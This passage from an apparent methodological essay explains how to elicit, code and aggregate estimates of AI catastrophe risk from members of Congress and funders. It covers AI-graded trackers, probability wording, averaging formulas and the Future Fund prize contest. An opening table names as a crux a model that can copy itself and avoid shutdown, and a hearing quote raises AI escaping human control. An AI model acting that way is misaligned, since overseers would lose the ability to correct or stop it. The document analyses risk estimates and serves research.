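| Steps | AGI by 2070, 80%; catastrophe before 2100 in that case, 12%; plus 0.4 points from AGI that arrives later |
| Why not lower | Companies are racing, and current safety methods are unreliable |
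| Why not higher | Expects smaller accidents to prompt strict regulation |
| Main crux | Testers find by 2029 that a model can copy itself and avoid shutdown: 30% likely; estimate becomes 17% if they do, 7% if they don't |
| Sources and people trusted | Carlsmith's report; two named colleagues |

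## Inferring views from public statements when no number is given

Most members of Congress have never given a probability of an AI catastrophe, and few would agree to an interview to produce one. But they talk about AI in hearings, speeches and social media posts, and a researcher can grade these statements on a scale, which social scientists call coding. This method is cheap and covers members who would ignore a survey. However, the grade is based on what a member says, which may be quite different from what the member believes.

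### From quotations to grades

Coders first collect statements, and they need to search equally hard for every member. If they spent an hour on a senator famous for speaking about AI and five minutes on an obscure first-term representative, the difference between the two grades would partly reflect how long the coders searched.

The next step is to define the scale. "Concerned about AI" is a poor category because it includes members who worry only about jobs or deepfakes. A stricter rule would give the top grade only to members who say, in their own words, that AI could kill most people or permanently take away their power. The scale also needs separate categories for members who dismiss the risk and members who have never mentioned it.

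To check the grades, two people should grade the same sample without seeing each other's answers. Their raw rate of agreement can be misleading. If each marks 10% of members as concerned, purely at random, they will still agree about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

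Coders who agree on 91% of members would score (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5, only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Each grade also needs a date and the quotation behind it, because members change their minds and readers may disagree with the coder.

### Roe's tracker, January 2026

Zephaniah Roe spent a few hundred dollars on AI models to research every member of Congress and published the results in *What Washington Says About AGI*. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's statements. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on how "AGI-pilled" they were (slang for taking the prospect of AGI seriously), how concerned they were about existential risk, and how focused they were on competition with China.

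Roe's instructions described the politician most concerned about existential risk as one who thinks AI endangers humanity, not just the United States. On the China scale, a score of 0 meant that the member did not mention China or thought it irrelevant to AI. A score of 50 meant that China was one motive among several, and 100 meant that China was the member's only motive and that the member saw an AI race as a serious concern.

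A language model asked for a score may output 30 on one run and 90 on the next. Roe reduced this randomness by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. If a score of 30 had a 70% probability and a score of 90 had a 30% probability, the member would score 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 90 = 48. Such averages are more stable than single answers but harder to interpret. A 48 could mean that the member sounds moderately worried, or that the model's probability was split between scores for a very worried member and scores for a hardly worried one.

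Claude found no substantial quotations about AI for 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Roe judged that roughly 20 members took AGI seriously, and named 21. Ten of them are Republicans, which fits Roe's finding that awareness of AGI did not follow party lines. But taking AGI seriously is different from fearing it. By Roe's descriptions, seven cared mostly or only about winning a race with China. The other 14 showed some concern about safety, though Roe qualified several of these descriptions with "somewhat" or "maybe".

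Most members of Congress with the highest scores for existential risk were Democrats. Moderates in both parties seemed less concerned than members at either extreme, though Roe warned that the sample was small. A reader pointed out that Congress has few moderates, so a plot would show few worried moderates even if concern were equally common across the spectrum.

Roe checked every quotation in the article and many others, and found at least one minor mistake. Spot checks suggested that GPT-4o's scores were reasonable but noisy. Roe agreed with a reader that the data needed a second round of verification.

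### The AI Risk Record, November 2026

*Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) introduced the AI Risk Record, a website that gives members of Congress letter grades for their statements on existential risk from AI. An A or a B means the member has taken catastrophic risk seriously in public statements. Amram counted 42 senators and 120 representatives with these grades in the Congress that takes office in January 2027, or 42% of the Senate and 28% of the House.

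Senator Chris Van Hollen earned an A with statements such as "Frontier AI models pose risks for all of humanity today," while Senator Chuck Schumer got a B. Van Hollen's sentence, like the claim in Povaddo's poll that AI "poses an existential threat," is consistent with almost any probability estimate, so the grades don't show which senator would give the higher one.

Claude graded everyone first. Amram then checked nearly every senator's grade and changed a few, but checked the House less thoroughly, so the Senate figure is more reliable. Even the Senate grades may be skewed towards Claude's, because a person who sees a grade before choosing their own may anchor on it. Part of the gap between the two chambers may also come from publicity, since the average senator gives more interviews than the average representative and so has more public statements to find.

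The site also tracks members' positions on four safety policy topics, and Amram plans to update it weekly. A similar project, DConAI, covers a broader range of topics and charts support over time, though Amram thinks its grades have had less human review. Amram has proposed merging the two. Before any merger, the teams could compare their grades for the same members and calculate a kappa to measure agreement, which would be impossible once they share one set of grades.

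### Why the two counts do not make a trend

The two trackers' counts of members who take AI seriously, about 20 in January and 162 in November, are not directly comparable. Roe counted members who took AGI seriously, including some with no evident fear of it, while Amram counted those who took catastrophic risk seriously. Roe studied the Congress then in office and Amram the next one, which includes newcomers and leaves out members who retired or lost. Amram also collected Twitter posts, which probably turned up remarks that a general web search would miss.

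There were also more public statements to find by November. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that dozens of lawmakers promoted new AI proposals in September after a departing Anthropic researcher's warning went viral. Suppose 150 members had privately taken the risk seriously all year, and 10% of them had said so in public by January and 80% by November. A perfect coder would count 15 members in January and 120 in November, although nobody had changed their mind. And a grade based on the strongest thing a member has ever said can't fall, even if the member becomes less concerned.

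Some of the increase is surely real, at least in what members are willing to say, and that matters for predicting legislation. To measure it, a coder could grade only the members who served throughout 2026, twice on the same scale, first using statements made before February and then using all statements up to November.

### Beyer's one in 1,000

Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, who has been studying for a master's degree in machine learning, is one of the 21 members on Roe's list. He argued that Congress could not ignore existential risk while thoughtful people such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton worried about it. "Even if there's just a one in a 1000 chance," he said, such things happen.

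The words "even if" mark Beyer's 0.1% as a number chosen for the sake of argument, so recording it as his central estimate would be a mistake. He was saying that the risk would deserve attention at 0.1%, and someone who put it at 30% could say the same. In *Leading AI-focused congressman on legislative prospects for the tech*, a FedScoop interview from early 2024, he answered "I don't know" when the conversation turned to how real existential risks are, and said that he was trying to learn as much as he could.

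Beyer's remark shows that his threshold for concern is one in 1,000 or lower, since he might also refuse to ignore one in 10,000. It doesn't show his risk tolerance, because he never said that he would give up AI's benefits to avoid a risk of that size. According to ARLnow's *Bias, deepfakes and "Skynet"-style risks are among Beyer's AI priorities*, he told a business audience later in 2024 that AI would be the greatest breakthrough in centuries and that Congress did not want to discourage innovation. He also told them that existential risk was something "we have to treat … as real".

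ARLnow's article opens by attributing to Beyer the view that there is "a slight chance" AI could doom everyone. Those are the reporter's words, and Beyer does not mention a chance of any size in the article's quotations from him. A coder or AI model that relied on the opening sentence would credit him with a judgement he may never have made.

His record also shows why grades need dates. In April 2023, TMZ (2023) reported that he was not swayed by an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. He thought the signatories were trying to hold back competitors, and complained that they hadn't explained any specific risks. A coder would have given him a low grade that month and a much higher one a year later. Asking him one follow-up question, whether his own estimate was above or below one in 1,000, would have been more informative than either grade.

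### When words and beliefs differ

Anusha Mathur, an editor at the news outlet NOTUS, graded 256 members as critical of AI, positive about it or mixed, based on their statements and the bills they had proposed. In June 2026 Mathur asked the members whether their grades were right, which neither Roe nor Amram reports doing. Ten agreed to interviews and 38 sent statements.

The first version had a dozen more Democrats in the "critical" group than the final one. Their press staff objected that the label was too simple. Representative Dave Min had said at a roundtable that he feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not deal with AI's challenges. He later sent a statement that praised AI's innovations and noted its dangers, and Mathur moved him to "mixed".

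About 80 Democrats (nearly 60%) ended up graded critical, so roughly one in eight of those first graded critical had moved. About 80 Republicans were graded positive, and none asked to move. If the first grades had simply been inaccurate, we would expect some objections from both groups. Mathur thought Democrats were reluctant to appear fully anti-AI, though "critical" may also just sound harsher than "positive". Either way, the replies show how an office wants voters and donors to see its member. Min's remark at the roundtable may be better evidence of what he believes, because he made it before anyone asked him to approve a label.

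Incentives can push public statements toward more or less concern about AI. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom* suggested that work on an AI safety bill could lend credibility to one House Democrat's campaign for a leadership post. A Brookings Institution scholar told Mathur that the AI industry's election spending affects members of Congress, presumably by making them less critical.

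One of Roe's readers, who works in policy, recommended comparing what members say with how they vote, because someone can express concern and still find a flaw in every bill that addresses it. Votes have more consequences for members than statements do, but they are harder to interpret. The House Democrat's bill drew criticism from her own party because a draft could have limited state regulation of AI, so a colleague who feared catastrophe might still have opposed it. Signatures on a statement, such as the one ControlAI asks legislators to support, are at least easy to compare, since everyone endorses the same words.

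Hearings create a different problem, because members often repeat a witness's view to ask about it. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Jill Tokuda telling a witness at a June 2025 House hearing that his testimony made clear that artificial superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats. She then asked whether a loss of control could produce an independent AI that the world would have to contend with. Roe counted her among the members concerned about safety, and noted that she had made very few public statements. Her question is some evidence of concern, but politicians often ask about things they don't believe.

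At the same hearing, Representative Dusty Johnson, who is not on Roe's list, said he suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many committee members, and added that anyone who didn't feel urgency was not paying attention. The first remark is about other people, so only the second should count towards his grade.

Members also don't write everything published under their names. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the Congressional Record since 2023 through software that detects AI-written text. The software classed about 3% of floor speeches as largely AI-written, compared with 26% of "extensions of remarks", the written material that members add to the record without delivering it. The AI-written speeches tended to use "we" instead of "I" and to mention fewer specifics. A coder should therefore trust an unscripted answer to a reporter more than a polished tribute drafted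 by a staffer or a chatbot.

Decker's work also offers some support for using AI models as graders. Claude rated the ideology of speeches and bills, and its ratings correlated well with an established measure of members' ideology. No such measure exists for belief in existential risk, so nobody can check Roe's or Amram's grades in the same way.

The 151 members without substantial quotations are the hardest to code, because they may never have thought about AI, may consider talk of catastrophe absurd, or may be worried and see no advantage in saying so. In early 2026, MeriTalk reported Beyer's impression that about 25 of 430 House members were paying serious attention to AI policy. This suggests that most of the silent members were silent because they were not paying attention, but Beyer was guessing, and a member can follow AI policy closely without worrying about extinction.

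### How likely is "likely"?

Even a member who talks about likelihood usually does so in words, which people can interpret very differently. Sherman Kent gives an example in *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951, before he ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, he helped write an intelligence estimate that called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65:35 in favour of an attack, which startled a State Department official who had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

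Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which the CIA later declassified, found general agreement about what "probable" and its near equivalents mean, but much disagreement about other expressions.

The US intelligence community now has a standard for such words. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires analysts who express likelihood to use these terms:

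| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive also forbids analysts from stating their confidence and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" could easily confuse the two.

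On this scale, Beckstead's 15% chance of catastrophe counts as "very unlikely". A senator who calls an AI catastrophe very unlikely could therefore have the same estimate as a funder prepared to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on the problem, yet most coders would classify their views as opposed. The scale also goes no lower than 1%, so it has no term for Beyer's estimate of one in 1,000 or for the extinction risk estimated by most of the Barometer's respondents.

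Even the intelligence analysts for whom the standard was written may not follow it. An intelligence practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief called analysts "quite unlikely" to consult it and explained this as less than 30% of the time, whereas the standard defines "unlikely" as 20% to 45%. Legislators have no reason to know the standard, so a coder who converts a senator's "likely" to 55–80% is guessing what the senator meant.

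Legislators often talk about AI risk without using any of the words in the table. Representative Ted Lieu, for example, has said that AI could "destroy the world, literally". "Could" implies little more than a probability above zero, so a coder should record the quotation and leave his central estimate blank.

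## Summarising many answers in one figure

Four Open Philanthropy staff members gave estimates of 50%, 50%, 35% and 6% in Bensinger's 2021 survey. Common formulas for combining these into a single figure for the organisation's staff give results from 27% to 43%.

Respondents estimated how likely it was that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". The question had no deadline, and an outcome could count even if nobody died. Bensinger quoted the four answers in 2022, replying to someone who thought the leading funders needed persuading that the risk from AGI was well above 35%. He warned that the four people might not represent their colleagues.

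### Four formulas

The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order, or the point halfway between the middle two if there is an even number of answers. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product. Analysts can apply it to the probabilities or to the odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, and 6% corresponds to odds of 0.06/0.94, or about 0.064.

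| Summary | Formula | The four answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Middle answer | (0.35 + 0.50) / 2 | 42.5% |
| Arithmetic mean | (*p₁* + … + *pₙ*) / *n* | 1.41 / 4 | 35.3% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | (*p₁* × … × *pₙ*)^(1/*n*) | 0.00525^(1/4) | 26.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds | *O* / (1 + *O*), where *O* = (*o₁* × … × *oₙ*)^(1/*n*) and *oᵢ* = *pᵢ* / (1 − *pᵢ*) | *O* = (1 × 1 × 0.538 × 0.064)^(1/4) = 0.431 | 30.1% |

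The median is well above 35%, the arithmetic mean is almost exactly 35%, and both geometric means are below it. Depending on the formula, Bensinger's correspondent could have concluded that these staff already agreed or that they still needed persuading.

Most of the difference comes from the one person who answered 6%. The next table shows the effect of lowering that person's answer while keeping the other three the same.

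| Lowest answer | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 42.5% | 35.3% | 26.9% | 30.1% |
| 0.6% | 42.5% | 33.9% | 15.1% | 19.3% |
| One in a million | 42.5% | 33.8% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

### Choosing between them

The median is the safest choice when some answers may be mistakes or jokes, because making an extreme answer more extreme doesn't change the median. This is a weakness when the extreme answer is well founded. If the fourth person had excellent evidence that the risk was one in a million, the median would still be 42.5%.

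Very high answers can shift the arithmetic mean a lot, but very low ones have little effect. Suppose 87 people say 1% and one says 99%. The arithmetic mean more than doubles, to 2.1%, while the geometric mean of odds rises only to 1.1%. If that one person instead says one in a trillion, the arithmetic mean barely changes and the geometric mean of odds falls to about 0.8%. A single answer of exactly 0% makes the geometric mean zero, whether of probabilities or of odds, regardless of the other answers. The analyst therefore has to replace it with a small number and should report the number used.

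The geometric mean of probabilities can also give results for an event and its absence that total less than 100%. A comment under *Aggregating forecasts* gives the example of Alice, who forecasts an 80% chance of rain, and Bob, who forecasts 99%. The geometric mean of their probabilities of rain is 89.0%. Their probabilities of no rain are 20% and 1%, with a geometric mean of 4.5%, so the two results total only 93.5%. Using odds gives 95.2% for rain and 4.8% for no rain. The four staff's geometric means also fall short of 100%, at 26.9% for the bad outcome and 62.5% for its absence. Scaling these to total 100% gives 30.1% for the bad outcome, which is the same as the geometric mean of odds, so there is little reason to use the unscaled version.

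The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether the analyst combines the answers before or after everyone updates on new evidence, a property statisticians call external Bayesianity. Suppose all four staff read a report whose findings are three times as likely if the bad outcome is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each of them should triple their odds, which raises the geometric mean of odds from 30.1% to 56.4% in either order. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 57.0% and combining first gives 62.0%. The median also gives the same result in either order when the number of answers is odd, since tripling everyone's odds doesn't change who is in the middle.

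The geometric mean of odds has a slightly better forecasting record than the median or the arithmetic mean. It beat both in a comparison using 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions. On about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its average squared error was 0.130, against 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the arithmetic mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts reduced the arithmetic mean's error to 0.122, about twice the improvement from switching to the geometric mean of odds. None of these questions resembled human extinction, and the choice of formula matters more for extinction because the answers are further apart. When every answer lies between 10% and 90%, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds usually differ by three percentage points or less.

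Some analysts go further and "extremise" the result by raising the combined odds to a power above 1. They reason that people who each hold a different piece of the evidence would be more confident if they pooled it. With a power of 2.5, the staff's 30.1% would become 10.8%. Extremising helped with the geopolitical questions but not with the Metaculus ones. For AI catastrophe, there is no record from which to choose the power, and many forecasters' evidence overlaps because they have read the same few reports.

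A card game shows why the overlap matters. Three players each draw one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the king wins. The first two players each look at their own card and give the third player a 50% chance of winning, so neither of them has the king. The third player must therefore have it and is certain to win, yet all four formulas give 50%. No formula that uses only the estimates can be right in every case, which is another reason to record the reasoning behind them.

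### When the figure will guide a decision

*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who has heard 10% from one expert and 1% from another and has no idea which to trust. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. The arithmetic mean gives 5.5%, which is also the probability if one of the experts is right and each is equally likely to be.

The choice between the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds can decide a grant. Suppose a foundation director should fund a safety programme instead of a health programme if the risk of an AI catastrophe is above 4%. One adviser says the risk is 10% and another says 0.1%. The safety programme would save 10,000 lives in expectation if the first adviser is right and 100 if the second is. A director who gives each adviser an even chance of being right should expect it to save 5,050 lives, which corresponds to the arithmetic mean of 5.05%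 and is more than the health programme's 4,000. The geometric mean of odds gives a risk of about 1%, and a director who used that figure would fund the health programme.

Suppose the second adviser says one in a billion. The arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds drops to about 0.001%, and the safety programme appears to save one life. That would be a strange conclusion for a director who still thinks the first adviser is as likely to be right as wrong.

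The geometric mean makes more sense if the second adviser has inside knowledge and the first is making a rough guess. The director would then want the result to depend on whether the second adviser said one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. That change lowers the geometric mean of odds from 1.04% to 0.33%, while the arithmetic mean stays at about 5%.

The right way to combine one person's estimates across scenarios is the arithmetic mean, weighted by how likely the person thinks each scenario is. For example, an official might think AI is equally likely to prove easy or hard to control, and put the risk of catastrophe at 1% if it is easy and 40% if it is hard. Exactly one of these scenarios will turn out to be true, so her overall estimate should be 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 40% = 20.5%. The geometric mean of odds would give 7.6%. If she used that figure to price a ticket that pays $100 when the catastrophe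 happens, she would sell it for $7.60 while expecting to pay out $20.50 on average.

How to combine estimates of 1% and 40% from two officials depends on whether each has allowed for the other's theory being right. If they have, both answers are considered judgements on the same question, and the geometric mean of odds is reasonable. If each has worked out the consequences of one theory and ignored the other, their answers are closer to scenarios, and the arithmetic mean is better. An interviewer can find out which is the case by asking whether the estimate includes the chance that the person's whole approach is wrong.

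### The dispute over "Dissolving AI risk"

Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry to the Future Fund's contest, shows how much can depend on the choice of summary figure. It puts the best estimate of the risk at about 1.6%, assuming that someone invents AGI.

Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums, of whom 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert. They gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's argument, each conditional on the ones before. Bates averaged the answers for each step, using the geometric mean of odds, and multiplied the averages to get 18.7%. When Bates asked for the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2%.

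To account for uncertainty about each step, Bates then simulated 5,000 possible worlds. For each one, a computer picked one respondent's answer to the first step at random, another's to the second, and so on, then multiplied the six answers together. Just over half of the worlds had a risk below 3%, because a single very low answer makes the whole product low. A high answer can't make up for it, since even multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged. The geometric mean of odds across the worlds was 1.6%, and the arithmetic mean was 9.65%.

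A reader who worked at the FTX Foundation, but had no part in judging the contest, objected that the 1.6% could not represent fair betting odds, which the fund had asked for. For example, a player might win a game only if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and the player considers these equally likely. The chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, so the player should treat it as 25%. At that probability, a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of about 9%, at which the same bet would appear to lose $11 on average, so a player who relied on it would turn down a profitable bet.

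The simulation's results support the objection. The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the simulated worlds. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35% = 2.7% to the overall probability, which therefore cannot be 1.6%.

Bates replied that the geometric mean of odds was only a weak preference and that the fund had not required entrants to share its idea of probability. Bates also disowned a footnote that had tried to connect the choice of mean to betting, and said the argument was really about the distribution. On this view, funders should put more effort into finding out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world, since the two call for different plans.

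Bates compared this to buying a house that a bad electrician may have wired. The house has a 50% chance of catching fire each year if he did the wiring, and a 1% chance if he didn't. A sensible buyer finds out who did the wiring instead of planning for the average risk.

That is a good argument for research, but the buyer needs insurance in the meantime. If the electrician wired one house in five, an insurer has to charge for a 10.8% risk. An insurer that charged for the weighted geometric mean of odds, about 2.5%, would go bankrupt.

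Other readers questioned the random mixing of respondents. Suppose Aida gives 10% for each of the six steps and Bjorn gives 99%. Aida's answers multiply to one in a million and Bjorn's to 94%, and the arithmetic mean of the two is 47%. If a computer draws each step at random from one of them, the mean falls to 2.6%, because most simulated worlds combine some of Aida's low answers with some of Bjorn's high ones. This would be reasonable if their views on the six steps were unrelated, but someone who expects AI to be easy to control probably also expects people to contain it when something goes wrong.

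Bates checked this by multiplying each respondent's own answers, and accepted that the mixing might have roughly halved the result. Bates thought this was tolerable, given uncertainty of a factor of ten or more. The table lists the figures from the same 42 people.

| Treatment of the answers | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated worlds | 1.6% | 9.65% |
| Simulated worlds, without the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each step | About 7% | – |
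| Each person's own six answers multiplied | 2.3% | 17.3% |
| Answers to each step averaged, then multiplied | 18.7% | – |
| Direct question about the overall risk | 23.2% | – |

If a funder regards the respondents as 42 rival theories, one of which is right, the appropriate figure from the six steps is 17.3%, slightly higher than the 15% that Bates was trying to correct. A funder who regards them as 42 considered opinions could defend 2.3%, but would have to explain why the same people gave a figure ten times as high when asked directly. Bates did show that a multi-step argument can contain a large share of low-risk possibilities, but the headline figure of 1.6% depended on the formula and the mixing.

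### What one figure hides

The arithmetic mean of a skewed set of answers can be far from what a typical respondent thinks. In the Summit survey, for example, the mean was 34% and the median 25%. Reporting both at least shows readers that the answers are skewed.

When opinions form two clusters, a single figure may not represent anyone's view. The sceptics and concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* are an extreme case. The arithmetic mean of all 22 final estimates is 12.1%, which is six times the highest estimate among the sceptics and about half the concerned group's average.

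The median is no better here, and it can be unstable. If five committee members say 1% and five say 39%, the median is 20%. If an eleventh member then says 1% or 39%, the median moves to that figure.

The spread of answers can also be too wide to see on an ordinary chart. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 88 superforecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median was 0.38%, so about half the answers merge next to zero on a scale from 0% to 100%. A later analysis plotted the raw data on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten, and found that the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding people who answered exactly zero.

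The median estimate among the 29 AI experts in the tournament was 3%. All but two answered between roughly one in 1,000 and near certainty. Their estimates of extinction by 2030 varied much more, spanning about ten orders of magnitude.

The gap between the two groups also depended on the year being forecast. The experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 (0.02% against 0.0001%), but only eight times for 2100. The tournament predated ChatGPT, so the medians are out of date, but the same problem will arise in any survey that asks about very small probabilities.

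Much of this spread makes no difference to a decision. A funder would treat one in a billion and one in a trillion alike, despite the 1,000-fold difference, but could redirect a whole budget if the estimate rose from 2% to 20%. A summary for decision-makers should therefore also give the share of respondents whose estimates fall above and below the probability at which the decision would change.

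### A model summary

A good summary includes the exact question, the date, who answered, how many people did not, and the median and quartiles. The quartiles are the values that mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers, and they can show a split that the median hides. If every concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration gave a higher final estimate than every sceptic, the quartiles of the combined group were the two sides' medians, 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned participants. Anyone who also reports a mean should say which kind it is and how they treated answers of 0% and 100%. Publishing all the answers anonymously lets readers apply a different formula.

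No formula can correct for people who refused to take part, so a summary should give the number of people invited as well as the number who answered. Some of those who refused may reject the survey's premises. Scientific American reported that Dietterich objected that some AI Impacts questions required respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at every task.

The AI Risk Barometer's question about loss of control can serve as an example:

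Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology asked US national security professionals for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. It invited 350 people through its own networks and by referral, and 111 (32%) completed the survey. Among those who answered this question, the median answer was 33%, the lower quartile 15% and the upper quartile 75%. The 239 people who did not complete the survey may hold different views, and the sample probably over-represents people who consider AI an important policy issue.

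## Publishing a funder's estimate and paying for arguments against it

Surveyors have to persuade each decision-maker to give an estimate, and they learn nothing from those who decline. A funder can instead publish its own estimate and pay people to argue against it. The Future Fund tried this in 2022, but its backer, FTX, went bankrupt before the contest closed. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest the next year and paid every prize, though its organiser said afterwards that the winning essays had not changed the judges' views very much.

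### The Future Fund's offer

On 23 September 2022, Beckstead published three estimates and gave entrants three months to argue for changing them. The main prizes depended on how far those estimates moved.

| Proposition | Estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
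| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | – |

The fund also offered $200,000 for a new standard reference work on any of these questions, and the same amount for a standard critique of its position. Neither prize required an entry to move one of the fund's estimates past a threshold. If nobody won a large prize, the fund would give $50,000 to each of the three most informative entries and $15,000 to each of at least three more, for a total of at least $195,000.

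Beckstead wanted to test the common complaint that speculation about AI is foolish and that experts could easily explain why if they took the time. A prize of $1.5 million might persuade them to do so. The fund was also trying out prizes as a way to give money away. It reserved the largest prizes for big changes to its estimates because these would have clearer consequences for its grants and be easier to recognise.

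According to a footnote, the probabilities were Beckstead's own, and he based the 15% largely on Carlsmith's report. For the 20%, he began with a statistical method developed by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, which gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 before taking more detailed models into account. He expected hardware and algorithms to keep improving for some decades, but was extremely unsure how much computing power AGI would need. Recent progress in deep learning had persuaded him that AGI might arrive within five or ten years, but he had seen no argument for such an early date strong enough to move him far from the estimate his other reasons supported.

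The fund would judge the contest itself, and Beckstead acknowledged that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit that the spending was a mistake. So he arranged for Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, to choose a panel of superforecasters to review some of the entries independently. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly denied an entrant one of the main prizes, the fund would pay that entrant at least $200,000, with at most one such payment per proposition. The panel would see only entries that readers had nominated or voted for heavily, so it offered little protection to unpopular essays.

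### How strong an argument had to be

The thresholds are easier to compare as odds. A probability of 15% means odds of 0.15/0.85, or 0.176, and for 35% the odds are 0.35/0.65, or 0.538. An argument that moved Beckstead from 15% to 35% would multiply his odds by about 3. The table gives the factor for each prize.

| Starting estimate | Lower, $500,000 | Lower, $1.5 million | Upper, $500,000 | Upper, $1.5 million |
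|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 15% | ÷ 2.3 | ÷ 5.7 | × 3.1 | × 17 |
| AGI by 2043, 20% | ÷ 2.25 | ÷ 8.1 | × 3.3 | × 12 |
| AGI by 2100, 60% | ÷ 3.5 | – | – | – |

By Bayes' rule, winning $1.5 million for raising Beckstead's 15% estimate required evidence 17 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Winning the same sum for lowering it required evidence 5.7 times as likely in the safe world. Two independent arguments, each just strong enough to win $500,000 for lowering the estimate, would together bring it down to 3.1%, almost far enough for the $1.5 million prize. Two that were each just strong enough to win $500,000 for raising it would bring it up to 62%, which is too low for the $1.5 million prize.

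Estimates that multiply the probabilities of several steps are also easier to lower than to raise. Halving the probability of any one step would turn 15% into 7.5%, almost reaching the first threshold. Reaching 35% would usually require raising the probabilities of several steps, because none can exceed 100%.

Beckstead's estimate of 15% implied that the prizes for lowering it were more likely to pay out than the prizes for raising it, because the estimates he might end up with had to average 15%. If he had known the contest would leave him at either 7% or 35%, he should have given 7% a 71% chance, since 0.71 × 7% + 0.29 × 35% is about 15%. However, the factors are only a guide to the size of the task, because most essays rearrange facts that the judge already knows.

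### What entrants objected to

Beckstead asked readers to predict why the contest might fail to change the fund's mind. The most popular answer in the discussion under the Future Fund announcement came from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. He had started writing a case for higher risk but felt stuck because he didn't know which beliefs Beckstead's estimate depended on. He thought they had probably read the same arguments, so some other belief must explain their disagreement.

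Beckstead replied that he had pointed to Carlsmith's report for this purpose. He said it would help if someone explained why Carlsmith's probabilities should be different, or proposed other premises with their own probabilities. This gave entrants somewhere to start. But Beckstead had also called Carlsmith's final figure perhaps somewhat low without saying which premise's probability he would raise, so critics still had to guess what accounted for the difference.

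Another reader, Yonatan Cale, worried that if nobody won, the fund might conclude that entrants had found no flaws in its views despite a $1.5 million bounty, when they had only attacked arguments that Beckstead didn't hold. Cale thought that changing Beckstead's mind might take a conversation instead of a single essay.

A commenter called nostalgebraist asked why earlier criticism had made so little difference. Open Philanthropy had commissioned outside reviews of the reports that Beckstead relied on. Nostalgebraist read all three reviews of Davidson's statistical method as strongly negative. Of the three academic economists who reviewed the final version of his report on explosive economic growth, two thought such growth very unlikely, and one described the probability as "Like 0% low". Yet Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, had written that he believed more strongly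 in the importance of this century after examining all the arguments. Experts who already thought little of the funders' judgement would see no reason to spend months on an entry.

Davidson answered that he had published a response to every review. The complaints in two of the three reviews of his method were mostly about excessive precision, or about using a single probability at all, not that the estimate was too high. He agreed that the two economists gave much lower probabilities than he did, and said he had explained why he still disagreed. This was a fair answer to the suggestion that nobody had dealt with the reviews. But nostalgebraist had also wanted an example of a critical review that had changed the mind of someone now at the Future Fund, and Davidson didn't give one.

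Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, had a different complaint about the thresholds, which was that an entrant with good evidence on both sides would do best to leave out one side. He proposed paying for each shift in proportion to its size. If the fund paid $300,000 for every doubling or halving of the odds, for example, raising its estimate from 15% to 20% would earn about $150,000, and raising it from 15% to 35% would earn about $480,000. An entrant with one argument for higher risk and one for lower could collect for both. Sempere also feared that two essays might each move the fund halfway to a threshold and earn nothing, but the rules allowed partial credit for entries that crossed a threshold together.

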